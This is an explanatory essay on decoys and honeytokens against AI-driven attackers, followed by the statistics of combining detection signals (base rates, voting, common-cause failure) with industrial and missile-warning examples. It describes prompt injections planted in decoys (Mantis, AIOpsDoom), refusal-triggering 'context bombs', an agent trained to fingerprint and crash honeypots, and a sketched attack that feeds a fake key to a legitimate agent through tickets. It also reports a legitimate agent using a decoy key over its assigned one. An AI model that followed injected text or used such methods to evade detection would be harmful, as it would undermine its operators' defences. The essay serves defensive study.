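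Decoys cut people's targeting of real weaknesses by 22%, because people spent their attention on the fakes, but the models showed no statistically significant change. Horizon3 therefore advises defenders to use decoys as alarms and to assume that an AI attacker that has taken the bait is still going after the real target.

The white paper also concludes that greater capability doesn't make a model resist bait, but in its tests newer versions of the same models took less of it. Claude Opus took 92% of the bait in version 4.6, 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and GPT-5.5 took 72% where GPT-5.4 had taken 82%. These are too few models to establish a trend, but a defender shouldn't assume that the 78.5% figure will apply to next year's attackers. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, has also quoted a higher figure. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview sponsored by the company,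 that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time, but only four of the 21 models in the white paper reached that rate.

### Bait in a complete attack

Agents that carry out whole attacks have varied more in their behavior. In the puzzle tasks set by Golinelli and colleagues, they requested a fake page in 39% to 57% of the runs that contained traps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI attackers on web applications that had known security flaws and added decoys. One was ARTEX, run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is a freely available attack framework that was released in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. The other attacker was an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8.

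ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 attempts with decoys in place. In 20 of those, it had exploited no flaw, so the decoy was its only result. In five of the 30, it labelled something else a decoy in the same report. This resembles the behaviour in Horizon3's test, but here it would have had real consequences for the attacker, who would have received a false report.

Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Its instructions were to distrust conveniently placed items, such as leaked credentials and backup files, and to note any decoys, which may explain part of the contrast with its 73% in Horizon3's test. Submitting a secret is also a later step than touching a decoy. An agent can open a fake file, trigger the alarm and then decide the contents are worthless.

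Warnings also affect people. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers (people who attack systems to test them). Those who had heard that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably tell which assets were fake. The decoy vendor Tracebit repeated the study with AI agents. According to hrbrmstr, just mentioning possible decoys sharply reduced the agents' success rates, including Claude Opus 4.7's.

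Horizon3's researchers acknowledge that this result conflicts with theirs and call for research into why. Some of the conflict may arise because Horizon3 counted how often a model chose bait, while Tracebit counted how often an agent achieved its goal. A suspicious agent could still touch decoys while wasting time on checks or abandoning real targets. An organisation that announces its decoys might therefore lose few alarms and still slow the attacker.

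### Decoys designed to stop the attacker

Some decoys are meant to do more than raise an alarm. Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented in 2024, draws an attacking agent to a fake vulnerable service and answers it with a prompt injection. The injection can disrupt the attack. In an active mode, it gets the agent to open a connection that lets the defender control the attacker's machine. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note that the active mode is not generally usable because it can count as hacking back. They add that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, which would weaken both modes.

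CHeaT, a defence described in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), relies less on injected instructions. It exploits other weaknesses of language models, such as their biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into tokens. It hides real assets behind misleading information, plants honeytokens designed for AI attackers, and traps agents in loops. Cordeiro and colleagues report that CHeaT protected all eleven machines in its designers' tests, and that most of its techniques needed no prompt injection. The attackers in those tests had no special way to recognise deception.

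In July 2026, Tracebit tried another approach. It put text inside a decoy secret about a subject that commercial models refuse because of their safety training. An agent that opens the secret triggers the alarm and may then refuse to continue. Tracebit calls this text a context bomb and acknowledges that malware authors used the idea first, to stop AI tools from analysing their code. Text about dangerous biology worked on the Western models. For Chinese models reached through Chinese providers, Tracebit used Chinese text about politically sensitive topics.

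The test environment imitated a company's Amazon cloud account, with misconfigurations that opened ten routes of attack. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* names two Western models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. The models made 152 attack runs, some without decoys and some with a decoy that contained the text.

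| Result of the run | No decoy | Decoy with refusal text |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full control of the account | 57% | 5% |
| Gained full control and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Gained full control, Claude Opus 4.8 only | 93% | 0% |

The figures for full control and a lasting foothold come from Tracebit (2026). Its 152 runs were split among five models and two environments, which gives about 15 runs per model in each environment. That is enough to make a fall from 93% to zero convincing, but too few to rank the models reliably. Tracebit also reports that no run completed an attack path without first triggering a decoy.

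Tracebit has not tested models whose safety training has been removed, and an attacker who keeps running into refusals has an obvious reason to switch to one. The July experiment compared decoys containing the text with no decoys at all, so it can't strictly separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. The text would presumably affect the defender's agents too, so a security agent that opened the decoy secret while investigating the alarm might refuse to finish.

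A larger experiment suggests that ordinary decoys do little to stop an attack. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), the baseline environment contained standard decoys, yet agents achieved an objective in 70 of 71 runs. With nine kinds of trap added, such as a slow fake recovery service and an encrypted file that takes a long time to crack, agents achieved an objective in 13 of 70 runs. Eight of those 13 came from only ten runs with OpenAI's Astra, which took 81 minutes on average instead of nine. Tracebit excluded refusals from the count, so this result doesn't depend on safety training.

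The most effective single trap in Tracebit's tests was a fake security report that listed the real targets as decoys. Across GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models, it cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. It worked because these agents tried to avoid decoys, which the agents in Horizon3's test mostly didn't do. Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran each model against each trap about ten times. It says more capable models are already harder to deceive.

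Delaying an attacker matters even if the attacker eventually succeeds. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) recommends measuring how much computation a decoy makes an attacker use before reaching a confident decision, as well as whether the attacker eventually recognises the decoy. This recommendation is based on a laboratory test with 20 hosts.

### Attackers that ignore decoys or recognise them

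An agent that already has what it needs may never encounter a decoy. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, built a small web service holding synthetic records. Anyone with the right key could export the records, and a debugging page leaked that key. He placed decoys nearby, such as a backup file with a fake key and an outdated internal interface, and asked an agent to get the records. The agent used a model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single computer.

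The agent ignored every decoy, read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records with six requests. The same thing happened when the internal interface was set up to lead visitors through an endless series of pages. Without any decoys, the agent found the key but ran out of time trying wrong addresses. These runs show that an attacker can skip a decoy placed next to a real weakness, and that the decoy gives no warning if the attacker finds the weakness first. Ghifiardi ran each of the three set-ups only once, so the results can't show how often agents skip decoys.

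Decoys can also fail when the attacker knows what they look like. Many organisations use the same free honeypot software, and researchers have published descriptions of small errors in how it imitates real devices. Cordeiro and colleagues built two versions of an attacking agent, Rouxii, which used the same models and tools and sent the same kinds of probe. Only one version's prompt explained what the known errors mean and how to classify a honeypot.

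In 1,544 attack reports from three models and eleven network set-ups, the version without the explanation correctly identified 19% of honeypots, and the version with the explanation identified 97%. Both versions encountered the telltale errors about equally often, so the difference came from knowing how to interpret them. The version with the explanation mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

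The prompt made the test easier by describing the kinds of honeypot it contained. A honeypot with no published errors would be harder to identify, and a fake password in a file may have no technical flaw to find. The agent also had to connect to a honeypot to examine it, so one that raises an alarm at the first connection would alert the defender before the agent could identify it.

Rouxii can then attack the honeypot itself. Conpot imitates industrial controllers, and a single malformed message sends it into an endless loop. The machine still accepts connections, so it passes a basic health check, and in the researchers' tests Conpot's log did not record the attack. Until someone restarts the honeypot, a defender could mistake its silence for the absence of intruders. GasPot imitates fuel tank gauges and lets an outsider overwrite the station name it reports. The researchers told the maintainers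 about these flaws before publication.

### What decoys add after the leak is closed

After the agent skipped his decoys, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the leak had been. He then compared three versions of the service by running 20 attacks on each, using a model with four billion parameters. The first version still leaked the real key, the second had no debugging page, and the third offered a fake key on that page and cut off any client that used it.

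| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two protected versions clearly differ from the leaking one. In all 20 of Ghifiardi's matched pairs of attacks, the thief succeeded only against the leaking version. If protection had made no difference, the opposite result would have been equally likely in each pair, and the probability of all 20 pairs having the same result would be 2 × 0.5^20, or about two in a million.

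The fake key prevented no thefts beyond those already prevented by removing the leak. Ghifiardi calls this comparison his central result and concludes that closing weaknesses prevents thefts, while decoys help detect them. The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment could hardly have come out differently, because removing the only known weakness left no thefts for the decoy to prevent. Organisations use decoys largely because they don't know all their weaknesses, and this design can't measure how much a decoy helps when another leak remains open. The first experiment is closer to that situation, and its decoys failed, though it relied on single runs.

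Ghifiardi had told the agent where the debugging page was, so the 19 detections show that an agent will use a fake key it was directed towards, but not that it would have found one itself. In the remaining session, the agent read the bait but sent a key that the service didn't recognise, and it ran out of turns. Detection is still a gain, because removing the leak stops this theft but doesn't identify the client, which may go on to attack something else.

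Ghifiardi also tested whether an alarm could block an attacker quickly without disrupting other clients. On Google's cloud, he had an attacking client log in to OpenCanary, a free honeypot. He had given that client a valid key so that only the alarm could stop it. The service refused the attacker's key within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, and another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement in a system with almost no other traffic.

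Roh and colleagues use decoy touches to divert attackers. Once their software has confirmed that a client is an attacker, it sends all the client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. On 40 tasks, this cut real break-ins by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5. On the same tasks, it cut ARTEX's from 20 to none, with 31 valid runs. ARTEX also broke into none of 20 further applications, compared with 15 without the defence, although its exploits often worked on the copy.

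Decoys were only partly responsible for the defence's success. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic version of the defence, the confirming signal was an ordinary attack request aimed at a part of the application that the defenders had predicted to be at risk. In the other 23, it came from a fake page or another decoy. Roh and colleagues also compared their defence only with no defence. Blocking the client at the same moment might have protected the application equally well, although the attacker would then have known about the block.

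### A legitimate agent takes the bait

In his last experiment, Ghifiardi let groups of agents attack the service while another agent did legitimate work on it. In one run, the legitimate agent used the four-billion-parameter model and had the correct key in its instructions. It still visited the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. It did this because the decoy looked like a better way to do its job, not because anyone had tricked it.

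A model controlled the legitimate agent in three runs, and in one of them the agent touched the bait. In another, using the larger model, the agent saw the bait and left it alone, and in the third it ran out of time. Three runs are too few to estimate how often legitimate agents would touch decoys, and larger models may behave better. But the usual argument for decoys depends on the rate of innocent touches being close to zero, so even a small rate would matter in an organisation that runs many agents.

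Conventional software seems less likely to be mistaken for an attacker. Roh and colleagues ran a simple link-following program through their applications after 117 attacks. Their defence never classified it as a confirmed attacker and flagged it as suspicious only twice. The program did not log in, search or upload anything, so the test covered only a small part of what legitimate clients do. If the defence misclassified an ordinary user, that user would stay on the fake copy, because the defence has no way to move anyone back.

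A touch therefore proves less than is usually assumed. It shows only that some client requested or used the fake asset. Golinelli and colleagues point out that this is evidence of exposure and engagement but not of belief, since an agent may open a decoy once and move on. The record also doesn't show who was directing the client or why. With human staff, a defender could usually infer the purpose from the touch, because an employee with a working password has no reason to try one found in a stray file.

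Defenders can design decoys that help to identify the language model behind a client from what it writes. *Say Shibboleth* describes fake services that release their supposed credentials only after the client has filled in a form or written a short record of the change it wants to make. The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time, and the right software for running the model from four candidates in 92% of tests. This could link several attacks to the same set-up. But a company's own agents may well use the same model and software as an attacker, so identifying them doesn't settle whether a touch was hostile.

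### How an attacker could use decoy alarms

AI attackers move fast, which gives organisations a reason to automate their response to a touched decoy. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, which left defenders about eight minutes to react. An automatic response to every touch would fit into that time, but it would also give anyone who can cause a touch some control over whom the defender cuts off. The rest of this argument is inferred from the experiments, not from a known attack.

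An attacker would first have to find out which asset is the decoy. Rouxii suggests that this is feasible for common honeypots, at least if the attacker doesn't mind setting off an alarm. An attacker may recognize a honeytoken by using it and promptly losing access. The attacker then knows an action that reliably triggers a high-priority alarm.

The attacker could then get a legitimate agent to perform that action. Many agents read support tickets, shared documents or error messages that outsiders can contribute to. If one of these presented the fake key as the current one, an agent might try it. Ghifiardi's agent preferred such a key without any encouragement, and the agents that Pasquini and colleagues fooled with AIOpsDoom adopted a repair suggested by an outsider. The alarm would be genuine and the client correctly logged, but the automatic response would cut off the organisation's own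 agent. If that agent handled orders or investigated alerts, the attacker would have caused an outage or disabled part of the defence without breaking into either system.

The attack would be simpler from a shared network address. Ghifiardi warns that a service that identifies clients by address can affect everyone behind the same connection. An attacker on that connection could use the decoy openly and get the others blocked too, much as Cid's log entries made DenyHosts block strangers.

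Attackers could also use decoy alarms as a distraction. Defenders prioritise these alarms because false ones are supposed to be very rare, so a few deliberate touches from a disposable machine might draw more attention than hundreds of ordinary alerts. Over time, repeated false alarms from the organisation's own agents could lead defenders to exempt those agents from the rule, which would be a new form of the target conditioning that Patton and colleagues described for Snort. An attacker who later took over an exempt agent could then touch decoys without raising an alarm.

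To prevent misuse of its alarms, Ghifiardi's service rejected alerts that did not come from the real honeypot, replayed alerts, and attempts by a client to claim another's address. It also restored access after 15 minutes. The three checks ensure that a touch happened and that the service attributes it to the right client, but they don't show why the client touched the decoy. The legitimate agent in his experiment lost access because it really had used the fake key.

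## Why does one signal fail, and how much do several add?

Most of what an automated defender reads is harmless, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that write a million audit records a day. Intruders make at most two attempts a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about ten records. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, of which at most two are intrusions.

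Suppose a detector processes about 100,000 harmless events and two intrusions a day. If it catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, so only about 2% of its alarms will be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would raise that share to two thirds. The detection rate matters much less, because at that lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be correct if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

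People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by how rarely the detector makes mistakes and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson assumed his frequencies rather than measuring them. He compared his requirement with published tests and found that a few detectors came close to it, while others raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms. Those tests are now old, but the arithmetic still holds. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as fast.

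### How far an alarm should move the odds

The online shop, a busier site, has a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are right.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

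odds of an attack after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the signal appears in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | attack) / P(signal | no attack)

For the shop's detector, the ratio is 0.99/0.001, or 990. The odds before the alarm are about 1 to 100,000, and multiplying by 990 raises them to about 1 to 101, so the alarm is still almost certainly false.

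The detector stays quiet on 1% of attacks and 99.9% of harmless events, so the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. This lowers the odds that an event is an attack to roughly 1 to 10 million. Most of that reassurance comes from the rarity of attacks. Axelsson's calculation likewise shows that, even with a poor detector, an event that raises no alarm is almost always harmless.

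Decoy alarms are strong evidence as long as legitimate clients leave the decoys alone, because this keeps the denominator of the fraction close to zero.

### What an adversary does to the ratio

Engineers estimate both probabilities from past traffic or a test set. That data usually wasn't designed to fool the detector, but an adversary can change either probability.

Forging signals lowers the likelihood ratio by raising the false-alarm rate. Suppose someone sends the shop 10,000 harmless requests a day that match the detector's patterns. The detector and the real attacks haven't changed, but false alarms rise from 1,000 to 11,000 a day. The likelihood ratio falls from 990 to about 91, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand comes from a real attack.

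Suppressing signals lowers the ratio's numerator. If the adversary disguises an attack so that the detector catches it only 5% of the time, the ratio for an alarm drops to 50. The defender loses more when the detector is silent, because silence now has a ratio of about 0.95 and is no longer useful evidence about this adversary.

How far the ratio can fall depends on who can write the signal. An informed intruder sends whatever browser identification string the defence treats as harmless, and the ratio for that string falls to about 1. An identity provider's record of a successful sign-in is reliable until an intruder obtains a working credential. After that, the record misleads defenders because they still give it the weight of reliable evidence. The matching Rich header in Olympic Destroyer misled in the same way.

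A measured likelihood ratio is therefore safe to use only where an adversary would lose more than it gained by forging or suppressing the signal. Axelsson anticipated part of this. He noted that a vendor can't keep its signatures secret after selling the product, that attackers would vary their techniques to avoid them, and that an attacker might teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. He also cited advice from 1948 about electronic alarms in buildings. The advice was that a burglar should strike during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms, but an adversary who can forge alarms doesn't have to wait for such a moment.

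### What a second check adds

Suppose the shop adds a second detector of the same quality and responds only when both raise an alarm. If the checks are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 990 × 990, or about 980,000, and the odds rise from 1 to 100,000 to nearly 10 to 1. The table compares this with using one detector and with responding when either of the two raises an alarm.

| Rule | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right | Attacks missed |
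|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 9.8 | 1 | 91% | 2% |
| Either of two | 10.0 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

A single detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in a million to reach 91%, which is ten times stricter than the standard Axelsson feared might be out of reach. Two ordinary detectors together reach 91% but miss one more attack in every hundred. This is a very good tradeoff, and most of what follows covers the conditions it depends on.

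A defender with only one detector can try to get the same effect as several by waiting for it to fire repeatedly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies of this general kind, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Repetition helps against intermittent accidental errors, but much less against an adversary, who can usually send a forged request twenty times as easily as once.

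### How many checks an adversary has to fool

A defender with *n* checks can respond when at least *k* of them report an attack. An adversary then has to forge *k* reports to provoke a response, or silence *n* − *k* + 1 checks to prevent one, since that leaves only *k* − 1 able to report.

These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* by one means the adversary must fool one more check to induce a false alarm and one fewer to hide a real attack. The table below shows the choices for three checks. Its last two columns assume that the adversary tries to fool all three and has an independent 10% chance of fooling each.

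| Rule | Checks to forge to provoke a response | Checks to silence to prevent one | Chance of provoking | Chance of preventing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

No threshold is best against both provoking and silencing an alarm. Requiring two of three checks to fire is the balanced choice, but it's 28 times easier to provoke than three of three and 28 times easier to silence than one of three. Only adding checks makes both harder. To force an adversary to fool *m* checks either way, the defender needs 2*m* − 1 checks and a threshold of *m*. For example, forcing the adversary to fool three checks requires five checks and a threshold of three.

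Engineers in the process industries have long worked with this trade-off. A chemical plant may have several sensors that can shut it down when the pressure gets too high. In an example from *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, adding a second sensor and letting either one trigger the shutdown cuts the chance that the system fails when needed from 3.3% to 0.14%. It also doubles needless shutdowns. Requiring both sensors to agree makes the system twice as likely to fail to act as it would be with a single sensor, according to Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*.

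Many plants use two-of-three voting, which acts when at least two of three sensors call for it. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* describes it as the most complex and costly of these arrangements but very popular. It is three times as likely to fail to act as one-of-two voting, and it trips needlessly three times as often as two-of-two voting, because any of three pairs of sensors can fail together.

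Sensors in an industrial plant fail at random, so each counts about equally, but an adversary starts with the signal that is easiest to forge. Suppose a security team isolates a machine only when a traffic counter and the identity provider's records both point to an intrusion. To provoke that response, an adversary needs extra traffic, which is easy to generate, and a working credential, which is harder to get. The team then adds a rule that looks for suspicious browser strings, and isolates a machine when any two of the three checks point to an intrusion. The adversary can now provoke isolation by sending extra traffic and forging the browser string, without a credential. Axelsson had asked how anyone could be sure that a combination of security measures does not lower overall security, and in this example the added check lowers it by making a false alarm easier to induce.

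The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how hard a rule is to manipulate. If the defence acts when at least *k* of *n* checks agree, an attacker can provoke a response by forging the *k* checks that are easiest to forge, or prevent one by silencing the *n* − *k* + 1 that are easiest to silence. When every check must agree, a weak check does no harm unless it is easy to silence, because silencing any one check prevents a response.

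### When the checks share a weakness

All these figures assume that the checks fail independently. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, give the standard definition. Two items are independent if the chance that one is in a failed state stays the same when the other has failed, and positively dependent if that chance goes up.

Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. In one example, two pressure sensors read the same pipe through a single tap. If solids plug the tap, both sensors miss the rising pressure, however well each one works. Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures, location or maintenance staff. Two security products that read the same log depend on it in much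 the same way as the sensors depend on the tap.

Reliability engineers often describe the shared part with a single number. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, the method assigns a fraction of a component's failures to common causes and the rest to random failure of that component. Let each check fail with probability *q*, and let *b* be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared with the other check. The shared cause then strikes with probability *bq* and takes out both. Apart from that, each check fails separately with probability (1 − *b*)*q*, and both do so by coincidence with the square of that probability. The chance that both fail is about

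*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

If each check fails 10% of the time (*q* = 0.1) and they have no shared cause of failure, both fail together 1% of the time. If a fifth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together 2.6% of the time. For more than two checks, the exponent becomes the number of checks, as long as the shared cause makes all of them fail. The table uses *q* = 0.1.

| Number of checks | Nothing shared | 5% of failures shared | 20% of failures shared |
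|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 2.00% |

When 20% of failures are shared, the third check hardly helps and the next two add almost nothing, because the chance of total failure can't fall below *bq* however many checks there are. Shared failures also limit better checks. At *q* = 0.01, two independent checks would both fail once in 10,000 cases, but sharing 20% of failures makes that about 21 times as likely. At that point a defender gains more by removing something the checks have in common than by adding another check.

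Kenexis' figure of 0.14% for two pressure sensors is close to 3.3% squared, so it seems to leave out shared faults. If a tenth of the faults were shared, the chance of failing to act would be about 0.42%, three times as high.

Detectors can also share false alarms, and even a slight dependence makes their joint alarms much less reliable. In the shop's case, 91% of joint alarms were right because only one in a thousand of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second. But unusual harmless events tend to set off more than one detector. A large backup at three in the morning may trigger both a rule about data volume and an anomaly detector that flags activity outside normal working hours. If the second detector fires on 1% of the first one's false alarms, the shop gets ten joint false alarms a day and only about half of its joint alarms are right. If it fires on 10%, the share drops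 to 9%.

A single *b* is a rough way to model shared causes. Rausand advises modelling a known shared cause, such as the plugged tap, as a separate event, and using a combined figure for causes too many to list. Finding a realistic *b* for security checks is harder still, and requires evidence of how real checks fail.

### When the adversary chooses the input

Both *q* and *b* are averages over the cases that happen to arise. An adversary doesn't send an average case.

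Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a particular attack, and each of two checks misses 100 of them. If the two sets of 100 are unrelated, about ten disguises will get past both checks. An adversary who picks a disguise at random succeeds 1% of the time, as the formula for independent checks predicts, and has a better than even chance of at least one success after 69 random attempts. But an adversary who can rehearse on private copies of both products finds one of the ten beforehand and succeeds on the first try, even though the checks are statistically independent. This adversary needs only one disguise that fools both checks, and the failure rates don't show whether one exists.

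Rehearsal can take fewer trials than this example suggests, because an adversary can sometimes combine tricks. Suppose each check has a weakness that the adversary can exploit separately, and one request has room for both tricks. The adversary then needs about ten trials to find each trick, or about 20 in total, compared with about 100 when searching blindly for a disguise that fools both checks. The combined attack on Polygraph similarly put two tricks in one fake flow.

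The adversary can also create the shared cause of failure. A stolen password makes several genuine records support the same mistake, and a forged note can reach every agent that reads the log. A value of *b* estimated from accidental failures doesn't account for this, so I would treat the formula as an optimistic estimate. If it shows that another check adds little, that check won't add more against an adversary.

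Some pairs of checks fail together less often than independent checks would. Rausand calls this negative dependence, meaning that the failure of one item makes failure of the other less likely. In Olympic Destroyer, the copied header fooled the comparison of headers, but it didn't match the code, and that mismatch exposed the forgery. A second check adds the most when the change that fools the first makes the second more likely to detect the deception.

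### Systems that wait for agreement

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, introduced in November 2022, relies on agreement between signals and acts without waiting for a person. It gathers signals from laptops and servers, user accounts, email and online applications, and combines those that seem related into one incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It can cut a device off from most network traffic, disable a user's account, or stop a suspicious account from reaching other machines while leaving the account active.

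Microsoft contrasts this with blocking based on a single indicator. It says it keeps confidence in containment at 99% or higher, measured as precision on production data, so at most about one containment in a hundred should be a mistake. A system that started from the shop's odds of 1 to 100,000 would need a combined likelihood ratio of 9.9 million to be right 99% of the time, about ten times what the shop's two independent detectors provide. Microsoft's system probably starts from better odds, since it evaluates whole incidents instead of single events.

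The 99% figure measures only precision, so it doesn't show how many attacks the system misses. It also reflects the attackers Microsoft's customers have faced, most of whom presumably wanted to avoid containment rather than provoke it. Microsoft decides which containments were correct by combining the output of its models, correlation across its products, and expert review, so a well-forged incident might be counted as a true positive. Having many signals doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, because a thousand signals that follow from one stolen password are closer to one check than to a thousand.

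To limit the harm from mistakes, Microsoft runs new detectors in audit mode before releasing them and then deploys them gradually. Customers can undo every action and exempt particular accounts, devices or addresses, though Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection.

Missile warning has used a stricter form of agreement for decades, and real attacks are even rarer there. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences that duty officers held about unthreatening events between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 held to evaluate possible threats to North America. No attack occurred, so every alarm in that period was false.

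The system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile as a solid object. The military calls this dual phenomenology. The two sensors measure different physical effects, so they share few natural causes of error. Sunlight or a fire can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it won't produce a radar track heading towards North America. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that the United States still requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before launching a retaliatory strike.

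For shorter-range missiles, which threaten troops abroad, the US military instead prioritized speed and accepted more false warnings, because the missiles arrive quickly and troops who take cover for nothing lose little. Warnings of an attack on North America had to be unambiguous. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes these rules, which date from 2011 and which the military may since have replaced. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do, as well as on how good the sensors are.

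Two false alerts in June 1980 showed that agreement between sensors can't prevent errors that arise in the equipment that sends out the warnings. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. The North American air defence command, NORAD, constantly sent test messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages was randomly replacing zeros with twos.

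The fault arose after the data left both sensors, so using both infrared and radar could not have prevented it. Officers recognised the error within minutes, partly because the command posts also received some data directly from the sensors, which showed no launch. The numbers also followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault while looking for its source, and the crews started their engines again.

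Until then, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct data with NORAD's. For this decision, the command had moved from acting on either source to something close to requiring both. Hart and Goldwater still defended the quick alert as prudent, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape and starting the engines committed nobody to an attack. But the confusion that followed led them to ask whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if erroneous data had come first.

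## When do supposedly independent checks fail together?

Engineers who build aircraft and railway signals use a method from the 1970s called N-version programming to guard against software errors. Separate teams write programs for the same job, a computer runs all of them, and the system follows the majority or stops if they disagree. By the mid-1980s, an Airbus model used two such programs to control its flaps. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes, much as a defender with two detectors hopes that they won't both miss the same attack.

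### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs to one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

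The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure that follows from the published failure rates. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

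where *K* is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, *n* is the number of tests, and *P* is the chance of such a joint failure if the programs are independent. A value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% confidence level. The experiment gave 100.51.

The dependence varied a lot between pairs. In the table, the expected number of joint failures comes from multiplying the two programs' failure rates.

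| Pair (Virginia and California) | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| Programs 3 and 25 | 2,297 and 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
| Programs 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it was useless as a check on program 8. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs and failed ten times as often as program 20, but it gave the right answer on 287 of the 323 inputs that program 8 failed on. A less reliable check can therefore add more than a reliable one if it fails on different inputs from the program it checks.

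Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Yet this mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, and sometimes sat in different parts of the programs, but were triggered by the same kind of input. Counting the joint failures revealed this link, which reading the code of two programs side by side would not have done.

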